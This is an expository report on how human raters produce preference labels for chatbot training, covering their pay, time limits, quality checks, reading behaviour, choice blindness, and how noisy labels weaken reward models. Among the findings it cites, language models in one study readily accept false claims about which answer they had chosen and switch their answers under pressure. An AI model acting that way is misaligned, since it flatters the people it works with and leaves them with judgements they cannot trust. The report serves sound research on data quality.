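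| Time limit | Left after one reading | Wages per task (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes (Bard, 2023) | nothing, with 250 words unread | 0.70 |
| 10 minutes (Gemini, Sawyer) | 6 minutes | 2.67 |
| 15 minutes (Gemini, after the cut) | 11 minutes | 4.00–5.25 |
| 30 minutes (Gemini, before the cut) | 26 minutes | 8.00–10.50 |

The first row probably understates the time left for judging, since Bard's answers in 2023 may have been much shorter than 500 words. The other rows overstate it, because they leave no time for reading the prompt and the guidelines or for writing a justification. A slower reader, at 200 words a minute, would lose another minute in each case.

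Reading takes four minutes whatever the limit, so lowering the limit reduces only the time for checking. Halving the limit from 30 minutes to 15 cut checking time by 58%, from 26 minutes to 11. If each of the two answers made ten factual claims, the rater had 78 seconds to check each claim before the change and 33 seconds after it.

In thirty-three seconds, a rater may be able to find out whether a television has an 8K screen, but probably not whether a tenant can legally withhold the last month's rent, which depends on the country and perhaps on the contract. A hurried rater can still notice that only one of the two answers includes a question about the country. Experiments could test whether raters given more time actually use it to check facts.

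### What an extra minute costs the rater

Under a piece rate, the rater bears the whole cost of thinking for longer. If a task pays $p$ dollars and takes $t$ minutes, the hourly wage is

$$w=\frac{60p}{t}$$

Suppose a rater is paid one dollar per comparison and spends three minutes on each, which works out to 20 dollars an hour. If the rater spends two more minutes looking up the television's screen, the hourly rate for that comparison falls by 40%, to 12 dollars. The rater gets the same dollar whether the label is right or wrong.

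The clearest reports of piece rates concern images rather than chatbot answers. *El costo oculto de la IA en Camerún* (la diaria, 2026) describes Boris, a student in Cameroon whose name the newspaper changed to protect him. He marks pedestrians, cars and road signs on Remotasks, another Scale AI platform. He gets a few cents per task, and four hours of work may earn him less than the equivalent of one euro. *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them* (Hendrix, 2026) also describes data workers on platforms that pay by the task. Posada's research covers many such workers, but its evidence comes mainly from Venezuela. He based his book on 38 interviews, according to *Data Work and Platform Extractivism* (Posada, 2026).

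People who rate chatbot answers more often report an hourly wage, so the employer rather than the rater pays for an extra minute. For a rater on 20 dollars an hour, that minute costs about 33 cents. One more minute on each of Meta's 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 would have taken about 23,600 hours and cost roughly 470,000 dollars at that wage. An employer can limit this cost by setting a timer.

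Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* reports that Mercor, a broker that supplies experts to AI labs, pays its contractors more than 4 million dollars a day. The extra minute for Meta's whole dataset would cost about as much as Mercor pays them in three hours. Large companies could probably afford to give raters more time if they thought it would improve the labels enough.

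A timer can turn an hourly wage into something close to a piece rate. At 30 dollars an hour, again an invented rate, a rater can earn at most 5 dollars from a task with a ten-minute limit. If the platform stops counting after ten minutes, a rater who takes fifteen effectively earns 20 dollars an hour. If it withholds the whole payment for an overrun, as Victoria's account suggests, a rater who takes eleven minutes earns nothing, so even a quick search near the deadline could cost them the full 5 dollars.

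Unpaid waiting lowers the effective hourly wage further. Someone who waits half an hour between one-hour tasks that pay 30 dollars each earns 20 dollars an hour when the waiting is counted. Waiting also gives them a reason to accept whatever task appears next, even if they know little about the subject.

### Pay that depends on approval

Both hourly pay and piece rates can depend on whether somebody accepts the work. Outlier's terms allow it to hold back payment while it investigates a task. If it decides a worker broke the rules, it can withhold "some or all amounts accrued", according to Posada's essay, which Cook cites in *Scale AI platform offers US doctors up to $180 an hour*. It can also close an account immediately, without notice and for any reason.

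In principle, approval could reward careful work. If $q$ is the chance that a reviewer accepts a comparison, the expected hourly wage under a piece rate becomes

$$w=\frac{60pq}{t}$$

If reviewers accept 80% of three-minute comparisons, the rater on one dollar per comparison has an expected wage of 16 dollars an hour. If a fourth minute raises the acceptance rate to 95%, the wage still falls to 14.25 dollars. The extra minute adds a third to the time, so it raises the expected wage only if it increases the chance of acceptance by more than a third. For a rater who can go from 60% to 90% with the extra minute, the wage would rise from 12 dollars to 13.50.

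Losing the account would cost a rater far more than one rejected task, so raters may take extra care anyway. But the reviewer who approves their work can't know what happened to the user either. The reviewer can see that a rater ignored the guidelines or wrote a lazy justification, so raters have more reason to take care in ways that are visible when they submit the work.

Some raters don't trust the approval process. According to Dagens PS, one worker wrote on the review site Trustpilot that a platform had closed their account over alleged cheating, which they denied, and left 3,000 dollars unpaid. Courts are considering wider complaints about pay. Infobae reports that Scale AI and other defendants agreed to pay 12.5 million dollars to settle claims in California over unpaid wages and expenses. The defendants deny breaking the law, and the judge had not ruled on final approval of the settlement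 by 17 November 2026. A separate lawsuit in Texas alleges that Mercor monitored workers' screens and deducted hours before paying them. Mercor has asked for the case to go to individual arbitration.

### What raters earn now

Experts can earn high rates. Recruiters have offered up to 400 dollars an hour for a civil rights attorney, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*, which cites Bloomberg. Doctors can earn up to 180 dollars on Outlier for evaluating AI answers, according to Infobae. These are advertised rates, and the jobs often include writing difficult questions as well as judging responses.

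Project Lily, in which contractors rate ChatGPT's replies to real users, is closer to an ordinary comparison task. One rater living in North America reported pay of more than 50 dollars an hour, according to Point.md's *OpenAI angajează contractori pentru a citi conversațiile reale ale utilizatorilor ChatGPT*.

| Work | Dollars per hour | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Civil rights attorney | up to 400 | advertisement, via PYMNTS |
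| US doctor on Outlier | up to 180 | advertisement, via Infobae |
| Average expert at Mercor | 111 | Mercor's own figure, via Dagens PS |
| Project Lily | over 50 | one rater, via Point.md |
| Average AI trainer | 31 | Mercor's summary of data from job sites, via Dagens PS |
| Gemini raters, 2025 | from 16 or 21, by grade | workers, via Casilli |
| Rating chats on Outlier, from 2024 | mostly 17–20 | one journalist, via Nieman Lab |
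| Bard raters, 2023 | as low as 14 | workers, via Alba |
| Swahili work in Tanzania on Outlier | up to 12.50 | advertisement, via Infobae |
| Tagalog work in the Philippines on Outlier | up to 7.50 | advertisement, via Infobae |

Cook describes the doctor and the Tagalog speaker as doing the same work. But the doctor is also being paid for a medical qualification, so the gap between $180 and $7.50 isn't only due to the countries they live in.

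Workers can earn far less than the advertised pay. Dagens PS cites a report by the Finnish broadcaster Yle about a company that offered Swedish speakers 26 euros an hour or more for labelling data. Workers on LinkedIn described earning as little as 3 euros. Pay can also fall for the same work. One designer labelled videos for Meta at 21 dollars an hour until the project ended. Days later, according to Infobae, the work reappeared under a new name at 16 dollars.

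Raters who are paid more don't necessarily spend longer on each judgement. A doctor at 180 dollars an hour costs 3 dollars a minute, while a Gemini rater at 16 dollars an hour costs about 27 cents, so a company has more reason to limit the doctor's time. The higher rate pays for knowledge. A cardiologist may foresee in seconds that advice will end badly, when a generalist would miss it even with half an hour.

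### Raters who use AI or choose at random

Some raters save time by letting a chatbot do the work. The three contractors on OpenAI projects who spoke to Cox all said the rules forbid this, and two said people had lost their jobs over it. One said they saw it "all the time". Another contractor admitted using AI and shared what they said was a termination letter, which mentioned problems with the "authenticity" of their work. They told Cox they had needed "a little boost" and had felt no joy in the job.

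Internal documents support the claim that language models are banned, but not any figure for how many people break the ban. Mercor, which employed two of Cox's sources, says that it prohibits the use of language models and immediately removes anyone it catches. Its clients can't easily measure how many people it fails to catch. OpenAI's reviewers are not allowed to use AI detection software, which their instructions describe as unreliable. They look for signs such as repetitive wording and very fast work. A rater on a project with a tight timer could therefore get into trouble for working too slowly or too quickly.

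A fourth contractor, who has worked for several AI companies, said they either choose at random without paying attention or deliberately pick the worst answer to sabotage the training. IBTimes Australia quotes them as saying, "It does feel like I'm getting paid to make AI worse." They also doubted that this made much difference, because hundreds of other people rate answers too.

A simple calculation partly supports that doubt. Suppose attentive raters prefer one answer 73% of the time. If one in ten raters chose at random instead, that answer would still win 71% of comparisons. If those raters always picked the answer they thought was worse, it would win 68%. The preferred answer still wins most comparisons in both cases, but the reward model learns a smaller gap between the two answers. No one has published a count of how many raters behave this way, and the only evidence of deliberate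 sabotage in Cox's report comes from this one anonymous contractor.

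## Do more time or better pay produce better judgements?

Extra time and pay tend to improve a judgement when the person can use the added effort to find the right answer, and make little difference otherwise. Most of the evidence comes from tasks simpler than comparing chatbot answers, such as finding typos or deciding whether an article matches a search, because researchers can score those tasks against a known answer.

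### When a time limit helped

In *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016) asked online workers to judge how relevant documents were to a search topic. Unexpectedly, limiting the workers' time improved their judgements, and quality was highest at 25 to 30 seconds per document.

*Crowdsourcing Relevance*, Maddalena's doctoral thesis, reports a study in which workers rated news articles on a four-step scale from not relevant to highly relevant. The researchers compared the majority rating with labels from six master's students in information studies. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for a perfect match.

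When workers had no time limit, they took a median of 13 seconds. Those who took about 5 to 25 seconds agreed most with the reference labels. Maddalena suggests that answers given in under 5 seconds were spam and that people who took over 30 seconds were multitasking.

In later experiments the article disappeared after a set time. One version let workers answer as soon as they liked, while another made them wait until the time ran out. In the waiting version, Maddalena kept the total cost constant by using fewer workers per article as the time increased.

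| Time per article | Kappa, US workers | Kappa, Indian workers |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Up to 15 seconds | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Up to 30 seconds | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Exactly 6 seconds (25 workers) | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Exactly 25 seconds (6 workers) | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Exactly 30 seconds (5 workers) | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Exactly 50 seconds (3 workers) | 0.48 | 0.49 |

A maximum time on its own made little difference to these scores. The clearest gains came when workers also had to wait, probably because they no longer gained anything by clicking early. The result therefore supports a minimum time at least as much as a maximum, but the commercial limits that raters have described to journalists are maximums. The figures are also noisy, since US workers did much better at 30 seconds than at 25.

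With three workers at each time limit, the quality of judgements rose as the limit increased to about 30 seconds, then levelled off. Half a minute is probably enough to see what a news article is about, but not to check legal advice. Workers did worst on the two most technical topics, carbon monoxide poisoning and eye damage from ultraviolet light. Maddalena thinks time limits may suit general topics better.

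Judges in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022) had a task closer to a chatbot comparison. They answered questions about a passage under a time limit, and some also read arguments for competing answers. Several complained that 60 seconds was too short to read the arguments, so the researchers raised the limit to 90 seconds for half of the questions. Accuracy improved very slightly. The researchers later tried 120 seconds as well, and found that longer limits helped most when judges had no arguments to read. They concluded that a lack of time probably wasn't what held back the judges who had arguments.

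### Why a fast answer isn't always careless

According to *The Effect of Class Imbalance and Order on Crowdsourced Relevance Judgments* (2016), a minimum completion time can filter out workers who answer at random, but completion time is otherwise a poor guide to quality. In *Time-Sensitive Bayesian Information Aggregation for Crowdsourcing Systems* (2015), slower workers gave better answers on some items and worse answers on others, while on a third group time made no difference.

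Easy choices also take less time. Psychologists often describe a quick choice between two options with a *drift-diffusion model*, in which evidence builds up until the person has enough to decide. The evidence drifts towards the better option at an average speed $v$, with random ups and downs along the way, and the person answers when it reaches a threshold $a$ in either direction. If the random variation has a variance of 1 per unit of time, the chance of choosing the better option and the average decision time are

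$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2av}},\qquad T=\frac{a}{v}\tanh(av)$$

The formula for $P$ is the Bradley–Terry curve again, with $2av$ as the difference between the two scores. Suppose $a$ is 1. Raters then take an average of 1 unit of time to choose between two equally good answers. If one answer scores four points higher, they choose it 98% of the time and take only 0.48 units on average.

But a rater can also be fast because they settle for less evidence. Someone who settles for half as much decides the same four-point comparison in 0.19 units and picks the better answer only 88% of the time. An employer can't tell from the time alone whether a quick answer means the choice was obvious or the rater was careless.

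In principle, response times could make preference labels more informative. Raters would nearly always choose an answer that led by either four or six points, so a handful of labels would look the same in both cases. The model predicts that the six-point choice takes about 30% less time. But when chatbot answers are long, differences in reading time could easily hide an effect of this size. A strong preference can also be mistaken. A rater may choose quickly because the chatbot has convinced them, falsely, that a television has an 8K screen.

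In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven undergraduates compared 60 pairs of stories by language models, each story about 500 words long, and made six choices about each pair. The fastest student took a median of 108 seconds per pair and the slowest 418. Reading both stories in full in 108 seconds would require more than 550 words a minute, with no time left for the choices. Each student received $100 in total, so at those median times the fastest earned about $56 an hour and the slowest about $14.

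The researchers kept the fastest student's answers, pointing out that this student was an English major and professional reader who worked at a steady pace. They also recalculated the results leaving out one student at a time. Leaving out the fastest changed the preference rates by 0.2 to 1.9 percentage points, while leaving out some of the slower students changed them by up to 4.1.

This second check is weaker than it looks, because removing a careless rater would tend to shift the average only slightly. If six raters preferred one model's stories 55% of the time and a seventh chose at random, removing the seventh would move the average by only about 0.7 points. The students' consistency is better evidence. For six of the seven, overall preference clearly tracked at least one of the specific qualities they had rated, such as empathy or engagement, which wouldn't happen if they were clicking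 at random. They agreed with one another barely more often than chance, but that seems to be because they had different tastes.

### What extra pay buys

Mason and Watts reported in 2009 that paying people more made them do more work but not better work. They ran two experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money. Workers who were paid more also thought their work was worth more, so they felt no more motivated than workers who were paid less. But a quota system, in which workers had to finish a set amount to get paid, produced better work for less money than an equivalent piece rate.

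Later experiments complicated the finding about higher pay. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015), Ho, Suri and colleagues asked 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers to proofread an article with 20 inserted typos. Everyone was offered 50 cents. Some workers could earn another dollar if they found at least 75% of the typos that other workers found. They found 1.3 more typos on average than those offered no bonus.

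Workers who got the extra dollar unconditionally also found 1.3 more, but this cost $1.50 per worker instead of 97 cents. Their improvement is also harder to explain, since they had nothing obvious to gain by trying harder.

Ho and colleagues think that workers were worried about having their work rejected. On Mechanical Turk, an employer can refuse to pay for poor work, which also damages the worker's record. A worker who could lose $1.50 has more reason to be careful than one who could lose 50 cents. In support of this explanation, workers found 1.5 fewer typos when the researchers promised to pay the 50 cents to anyone who found at least one. Mason and Watts may have seen no such effect because their instructions had already given workers an idea of how much effort was enough.

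A 5-cent bonus had little or no effect, but workers found about 1.4 more typos for each extra dollar of bonus. Giving workers a target of finding 100% of the typos that others had found didn't clearly improve their work, perhaps because some gave up on the target.

In a second experiment, workers judged whether pairs of images were identical. Higher basic pay improved their answers, and a bonus for getting 80% right improved them further. It made no difference whether workers learned about an unconditional extra dollar before or after accepting the job, so gratitude for a pleasant surprise probably doesn't explain the improvement.

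Bonuses did much less for two other tasks. Workers copying out handwriting were already 95% accurate without a bonus, which left little room to improve. Workers transcribing short recordings of people with strong accents got only about 75% of the words right, and bonuses didn't clearly help them either. They may have been unable to make out the rest.

The tasks differed in whether effort improved the results. Each extra minute of proofreading was associated with 0.42 more typos found, and each extra minute on the images with 0.17 more correct answers. Workers who spent longer on handwriting and transcription did no better. These are correlations across only four tasks, but they fit Camerer and Hogarth's older review of laboratory experiments, which Ho and colleagues cite.

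Trying harder can help raters judge a chatbot answer when they can look up the facts, such as a television's specifications, much as it helps with proofreading. It may not help them predict what a particular landlord will do, which is more like transcribing an unfamiliar accent.

### When quality control rewards the common answer

Paying a bonus for good work requires a way to recognise it. Han, Maddalena and colleagues note in *Crowd Worker Strategies in Relevance Judgment Tasks* that existing methods mostly combine several workers' answers or include questions with known answers. Both methods can improve accuracy, but they may discourage a rater from reporting a problem that others have missed.

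Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) compared 14 incentive schemes in *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* and found that workers answered most accurately when their pay depended on predicting other workers' answers. Workers in the control group got 2.08 answers right on average, and the two best schemes added almost half an answer, according to Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011). One of the two cut workers' pay when they disagreed with others. These questions had correct answers, though, and trying to predict the majority will usually bring a worker closer to the truth if the majority is right.

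Paying raters for agreement reinforces whatever most of them already do. In the television example, about 65% of raters preferred the false answer. Suppose the same scheme gave a rater a bonus for agreeing with the majority of five others. If those five chose independently, most of them would pick the false answer 76% of the time, so a rater who spent several minutes looking up the specifications and then chose honestly would earn the bonus only 24% of the time. If the other raters had also checked, and only 27% of them preferred the false answer, the honest choice would earn the bonus 87% of the time.

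Planted questions avoid this problem if their answers are right. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that a planted question for preference data should have a clear answer and look like all the others. They found candidates by picking comparisons in which a reward model strongly favoured one response. For the 10% of comparisons where the model was most confident, its choice matched the human label more than 90% of the time on most of the six datasets they tested.

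They then tried the method on 90 people recruited online. Some saw these realistic planted questions, while others saw questions with an explicit instruction such as "Please select the first option". In both groups, people who got every planted question right also did better on the remaining comparisons, but the difference was larger with the realistic questions, so those were better at identifying careful raters. Everyone could earn a bonus, so the experiment can't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful.

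A rater who knows about the bonus also has a reason to do just enough to pass. Liu and colleagues analyse this with a model in which a company can't observe effort and pays a bonus to anyone who passes a test of $n$ planted questions. They prove an upper limit on what the company loses, compared with an ideal case in which it could control effort directly. The limit shrinks in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\log n}}$$

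Going from 25 planted questions to 100 reduces it by a factor of only about 2.4. If raters didn't adjust their effort to the test, the uncertainty about who passes would shrink exponentially.

The choice of test questions matters more for the time horizon. A reward model's most confident predictions are for comparisons on which earlier raters would probably have agreed. If those raters consistently believed a certain kind of confident falsehood, the model could predict the wrong answer with high confidence, and a rater who spotted the falsehood would fail the test. Liu and colleagues suggest that human experts review the candidate questions, which would catch some factual errors but not mistaken forecasts.

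Companies could in theory judge raters by the chatbot that their labels produce. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) explains that this is impractical because a chatbot's performance reflects many people's labels, becomes known late and is a noisy measure of any one rater's effort. Preference labels also usually have no "true" answer to check against. A rater who prefers disastrous advice can therefore pass every test and collect every bonus, as long as the advice looked good to other people at the time.

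### A possible effect of strain

Working conditions might also change what raters like. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that raters under sustained stress come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. Nobody has tested this on preference raters. The evidence of psychological strain cited in the paper comes mainly from content moderators, who review violent or abusive material.

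Their argument about averaging is useful even if the hypothesis turns out to be false. Let $p_0$ be the chance that an unstressed rater prefers the more comforting answer, $f$ the share of labels that come from stressed raters, and $\delta$ the amount by which stress raises that chance. The overall preference rate is

$$\bar p=p_0+f\delta$$

If $p_0$ is 50%, a fifth of labels come from stressed raters, and stress adds 15 percentage points, the overall rate becomes 53%. Ten times as many raters under the same conditions would still give 53%, because collecting more labels averages out random mistakes but not a shift in one direction.

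A reward model that fits this rate exactly would score the comforting answer 0.12 points higher than before. Reinforcement learning can magnify this small change. If the drift penalty $\beta$ in the InstructGPT training formula is 0.1 and a chatbot is trained to the formula's optimum, its odds of giving the comforting answer rather than the other one would be multiplied by 3.3. Real training stops short of that optimum, and all these numbers are illustrative.

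Raters who share an employer, a schedule and the same upsetting material may also shift together. This makes the average shift harder to measure, though not larger. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the example of 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between members of the same group. Their average is only as precise as one from about 48 independent raters.

The hypothesis predicts that raters' preference for validating answers will grow with the amount of distressing content they have seen. Testing this would require individual work histories, which companies hold and outsiders can't see. If a tight time limit made most raters slightly more trusting of confident answers, collecting more labels under that limit wouldn't correct the bias.

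### Accuracy and attention to consequences

The experiments on time and pay described here measured whether people found typos, transcribed words correctly or agreed with reference labels. They didn't measure whether people given more time or pay thought more about what would happen to someone who relied on an answer.

Raters may become more accurate without becoming more far-sighted. With ten extra minutes, a rater might check every legal claim in an answer about withholding rent and still not consider how the landlord is likely to react. Another rater might think of that within seconds. An experiment could measure accuracy and foresight separately by randomly varying raters' time and pay, then recording how many factual errors they caught and how often they chose the advice that turned out better.

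Ho and colleagues recommend that employers run a small pilot before offering bonuses, paying everyone a fixed amount and checking whether people who spend longer do better work. When the work is judging advice, the pilot's measure of quality would need to include what happened to the user. Otherwise, an employer could learn that extra minutes improve fact-checking but not whether they lengthen the time horizon of the judgements.

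## How do raters read and decide?

Raters often choose between two answers without reading both to the end, and they don't always make the same choice when they see the same pair again. Researchers found this by tracking raters' eyes and mouse pointers, repeating questions, and secretly changing what raters saw. It is much harder to observe whether a rater was thinking about what would happen to the user, and none of these experiments was designed to measure that.

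### Where raters stop reading

Anthropic published many of the comparisons that its raters made for the 2022 project, and researchers still use them to study how people choose. For *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) recruited 300 people online to judge 1,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of this dataset, with three people judging each pair. Readers saw blurred text and had to move the mouse over a word to reveal it, which gave the researchers a rough record of what each person read and for how long. They call the resulting dataset PreferRead. The average task had 356 words, with an 84-word prompt and two answers of about 135 words each.

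Raters skipped an average of 21.7 words in the answer they rejected and 15.6 in the one they chose, and the skipped words clustered near the ends of the answers. de Langis and colleagues suggest that raters often recognise the weaker answer early and stop reading it. Alternatively, raters may prefer an answer partly because they read more of it. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

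Either way, raters are most likely to miss whatever comes last. If the chatbot's confident advice to withhold the last month's rent ended with a warning that the landlord could sue, a rater who stopped halfway would miss the sentence with the most information about what might happen next.

On PreferRead's broader measure of coverage, raters paused for at least 160 milliseconds on 55% of the words in the answers. Readers rarely need to pause on words such as "the", so raters didn't necessarily miss the other 45%. Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, found a similar figure with laboratory eye-tracking equipment. Their 24 participants never looked directly at about half the words, even though the answers averaged only 58 words. All the participants had at least a master's degree and could skip questions they felt unqualified to judge, so low coverage isn't necessarily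 a sign of carelessness.

These participants spent slightly more time per word on the answers that the dataset's existing labels, not their own choices, marked as worse. A strange passage can hold a reader's attention without putting them off. One PreferRead rater lingered over a claim that mayonnaise is used as a weapon, then chose the answer that contained it.

People read answers from newer models in a similar way. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) used webcams and mouse tracking to follow 59 online workers as they questioned models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3 about topics they didn't know well. On average, the workers paid most attention to the early part of an answer, though some read steadily to the end and others barely read it. The workers tended to read further into the answer they preferred. The researchers excluded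 24 of the original 83 workers, partly for looking at too little of the text, so the results probably understate how much people skim.

Chang and colleagues then tried to predict which answer a worker would choose. Models given only the text were right about 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. A model that used reading behaviour, such as how long the worker spent on each answer and how far down they got, was right 64% of the time. The text models were trained on fewer than 700 comparisons, and both answers usually looked competent to someone new to the topic, who would have little to go on except the impression each answer made.

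### Slower readers disagreed more

Haste does not seem to be the main problem, because raters in PreferRead who read less of the text did not disagree more often. Pairs of raters who agreed had read 58% of the words on average and pairs who disagreed had read 57%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The pairs who disagreed also read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word against 315.

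The most likely explanation is that close comparisons take longer, as the drift-diffusion model predicts, and that raters disagree on them more often. Telling raters to slow down wouldn't make these comparisons easier.

In 54% of trials, raters went back to something they had already read. This was more common among raters who agreed with each other, and de Langis and colleagues interpret it as a sign of careful review. Raters went back and forth between the two answers about 18% of the time. This was more common among those who disagreed and probably reflects indecision.

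Raters re-read the answer they went on to choose more often than the one they rejected, in 38% of cases compared with 25%. Of those who re-read anything, 74% looked last at the answer they chose. This looks more like confirming a decision than testing it. Looking for reasons against the chosen answer would be a better way to find out whether confident advice might go wrong.

PreferRead is limited evidence about commercial raters. Revealing text with a mouse is slower than ordinary reading, and the participants earned a flat three dollars for a tutorial and ten comparisons. Agreement is also an imperfect test of careful reading, because three raters who all skipped the warning about the landlord could agree perfectly.

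### Swapping a rater's choice

In a 2005 experiment, Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly switched the faces and asked them to explain their choice. People noticed only 13% of the switches at the time. Many gave confident reasons for choosing a face they had rejected, an effect psychologists call *choice blindness*.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tried the same trick on people comparing chatbot answers. Fifty online participants each judged 20 pairs from Anthropic's data. After half of the choices, Wu showed them one answer on a new page, under a heading that said they had selected it as the better one, and asked them why. On four of these pages, the answer was the one they had rejected. The page didn't show the other answer or the letters A and B, so participants had to rely on memory.

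Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 participants missed all four swaps they were shown. One participant had chosen an answer explaining how the planet Venus came to be associated with the devil. The page instead showed an answer that called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

The 91% that went unnoticed is less dramatic than it sounds. Wu also looked at which answer each explanation seemed to describe:

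| Explanation | Share of the 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| Said that the page showed the wrong answer | 9% |
| Gave reasons that fitted the original choice | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that fitted the swapped answer | 21% |
| Too vague to tell, such as "Good response. I like it" | 35.5% |

Participants clearly adopted the swapped answer in only about a fifth of cases. In a third, they gave reasons that matched their original choice, perhaps because they wrote from memory without rereading the page. Nine participants noticed the swaps but never objected during the task, and described them only in a questionnaire afterwards.

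Wu acknowledges that professional rating software often keeps both answers on screen, which would make a swap much easier to spot. Language models sorted most of the explanations, with manual checks. The answers were only 50 to 500 characters long and came from the same 2022 dataset as PreferRead's. People might remember a long answer about their own problem better, or lose track of it more easily.

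Participants also made their original choices before anyone interfered. Someone can choose sensibly between two paragraphs about Venus and forget a minute later which was which, so the experiment doesn't show that the choices were thoughtless. It does cast doubt on explanations that raters give afterwards, such as the written justifications OpenAI requires in Project Lily. The raters in *PERSONAJUDGE* explained their choices aloud, but they at least had a replay of the session to remind them.

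Replacing people with language models doesn't remove the problem. Wu asked 15 models to compare answers, then calmly told each one that it had picked the other answer. Nine of them accepted this false claim no more than 1.5% of the time while they could still see their earlier reasoning. When DeepSeek-R1 could see only its choice and not its reasoning, its acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Wu also told the models that the other answer was much better and that they should reconsider, and the typical model switched about 91% of the time. All 15 models are well behind today's leading ones, which may behave differently.

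### What wrong labels do to a reward model

Wu next tested how much damage unreliable labels would do. Wu swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of Anthropic's 160,800 training comparisons, trained reward models on the result, and measured the damage in two ways. *Pairwise accuracy* is the share of test comparisons in which the reward model scores the chosen answer higher. The *reward margin* is the average difference between the chosen answer's score and the rejected answer's score.

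The margin fell by half in a model with 86 million parameters when 16.3% of the labels were wrong, and in a model with 2 billion when 32.6% were wrong. Accuracy dropped by only 2.5 percentage points with a fifth of the labels swapped, so a developer who checked only accuracy might not notice a problem.

The Bradley–Terry formula helps explain why. If a share $s$ of labels is swapped at random, an answer that raters prefer with probability $p$ will win a share

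$$p'=(1-s)\,p+s\,(1-p)$$

of the recorded comparisons. Suppose raters prefer answer A 73% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of one point. After a fifth of the labels are swapped, A wins 64% of the time and its lead shrinks to 0.57 points. The lead has nearly halved, but A is still ahead, and accuracy depends only on which answer is ahead. This remains true until half the labels are wrong.

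A smaller margin means the chatbot learns less from its raters. In the InstructGPT training formula, halving every score has the same effect as doubling the drift penalty $\beta$, so developers could in principle compensate by lowering $\beta$. But noisy labels also change some of the rankings, which a lower $\beta$ wouldn't fix. With 30% of the labels swapped, the small reward model ranked about a fifth of the test pairs differently from one trained on the original labels.

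Wu also used the damaged reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to the same prompt. A reward model trained on the original labels then scored the picks. As more labels were swapped, the benefit of picking from a larger set shrank, and it disappeared at 50%, where the labels are no better than coin flips. Yet even the worst reward model gave its picks higher scores as the set grew, so someone relying on those scores would have seen steady improvement.

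Mistakes about close comparisons did the most harm. Swapping the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the reward signal, while swapping the 30% with the largest margins left most of it intact. Wu also expects raters' choices to be least stable on close comparisons, but the evidence for this in *Aligning to Illusions* comes from the language models, not the 50 people.

These percentages can't be combined with the 91% from the swapping experiment, which measured whether people noticed the swap, not how many of their labels were wrong. Random errors are also less harmful than shared mistakes, such as the one about the 8K television, because shared mistakes can make a reward model score the worse answer higher.

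### Having no opinion and forming one on the spot

Raters don't always choose the same answer when they repeat a comparison. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared answers that GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 had written to their own ChatGPT questions. Three days later, ten of them repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices, and they preferred the same answer 68% of the time. They did so 74% of the time when they had originally called one answer much better and 59% of the time when they had called it slightly better, though with so few comparisons this gap could be due to chance.

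If a person picks their usual favourite with probability $p$ each time, two choices will match with probability

$$p^2+(1-p)^2$$

Matching 68% of the time corresponds to a $p$ of 80%, so these people behaved roughly as if they picked the answer they usually preferred four times out of five. This calculation wrongly assumes that every comparison is equally difficult, but it shows that people can have a real preference and still choose fairly inconsistently.

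Other inconsistent answers may have no preference behind them. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, borrow a distinction from survey research. A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who has no opinion but replies anyway, often to be cooperative. The political scientist Philip Converse described these in 1964, after finding that people's answers on some political issues were only weakly related over time. A *constructed preference* is a judgement that someone forms when asked, using whatever considerations come to mind. It partly reflects what the person cares about, but they may think of different considerations next time.

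In PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies on a 100-point scale, one person scored the same polite reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. An opinion about greetings probably doesn't explain these differences. Another person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model, but that reply could reasonably seem either balanced or evasive.

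Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which someone gave the same reply two scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. Four looked like confusion about the task, and one looked like a real but unsettled opinion. These proportions describe only the inconsistent cases, and the classification depends on the researchers' view of what a person could plausibly have an opinion about.

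A rater's choice carries no information about the future if it reflects a non-attitude, but a constructed preference may take consequences into account if something brings them to mind. A rater reading an answer about a tenant's deposit might think of the landlord's reaction one day and of the answer's friendly tone the next.

### Measuring inconsistency without repeated questions

Most datasets never ask a rater the same thing twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues also developed an indirect measure. They applied it to PluriHarms, in which people rated from 0 to 100 how harmful various requests to a chatbot were. Language models first sorted the requests into themes such as privacy and self-harm. For rater $a$ and theme $t$, the *inconsistency ratio* is

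$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{a,t}}{E\big[\mathrm{Var}^{\mathrm{rand}}_{a}(t)\big]}$$

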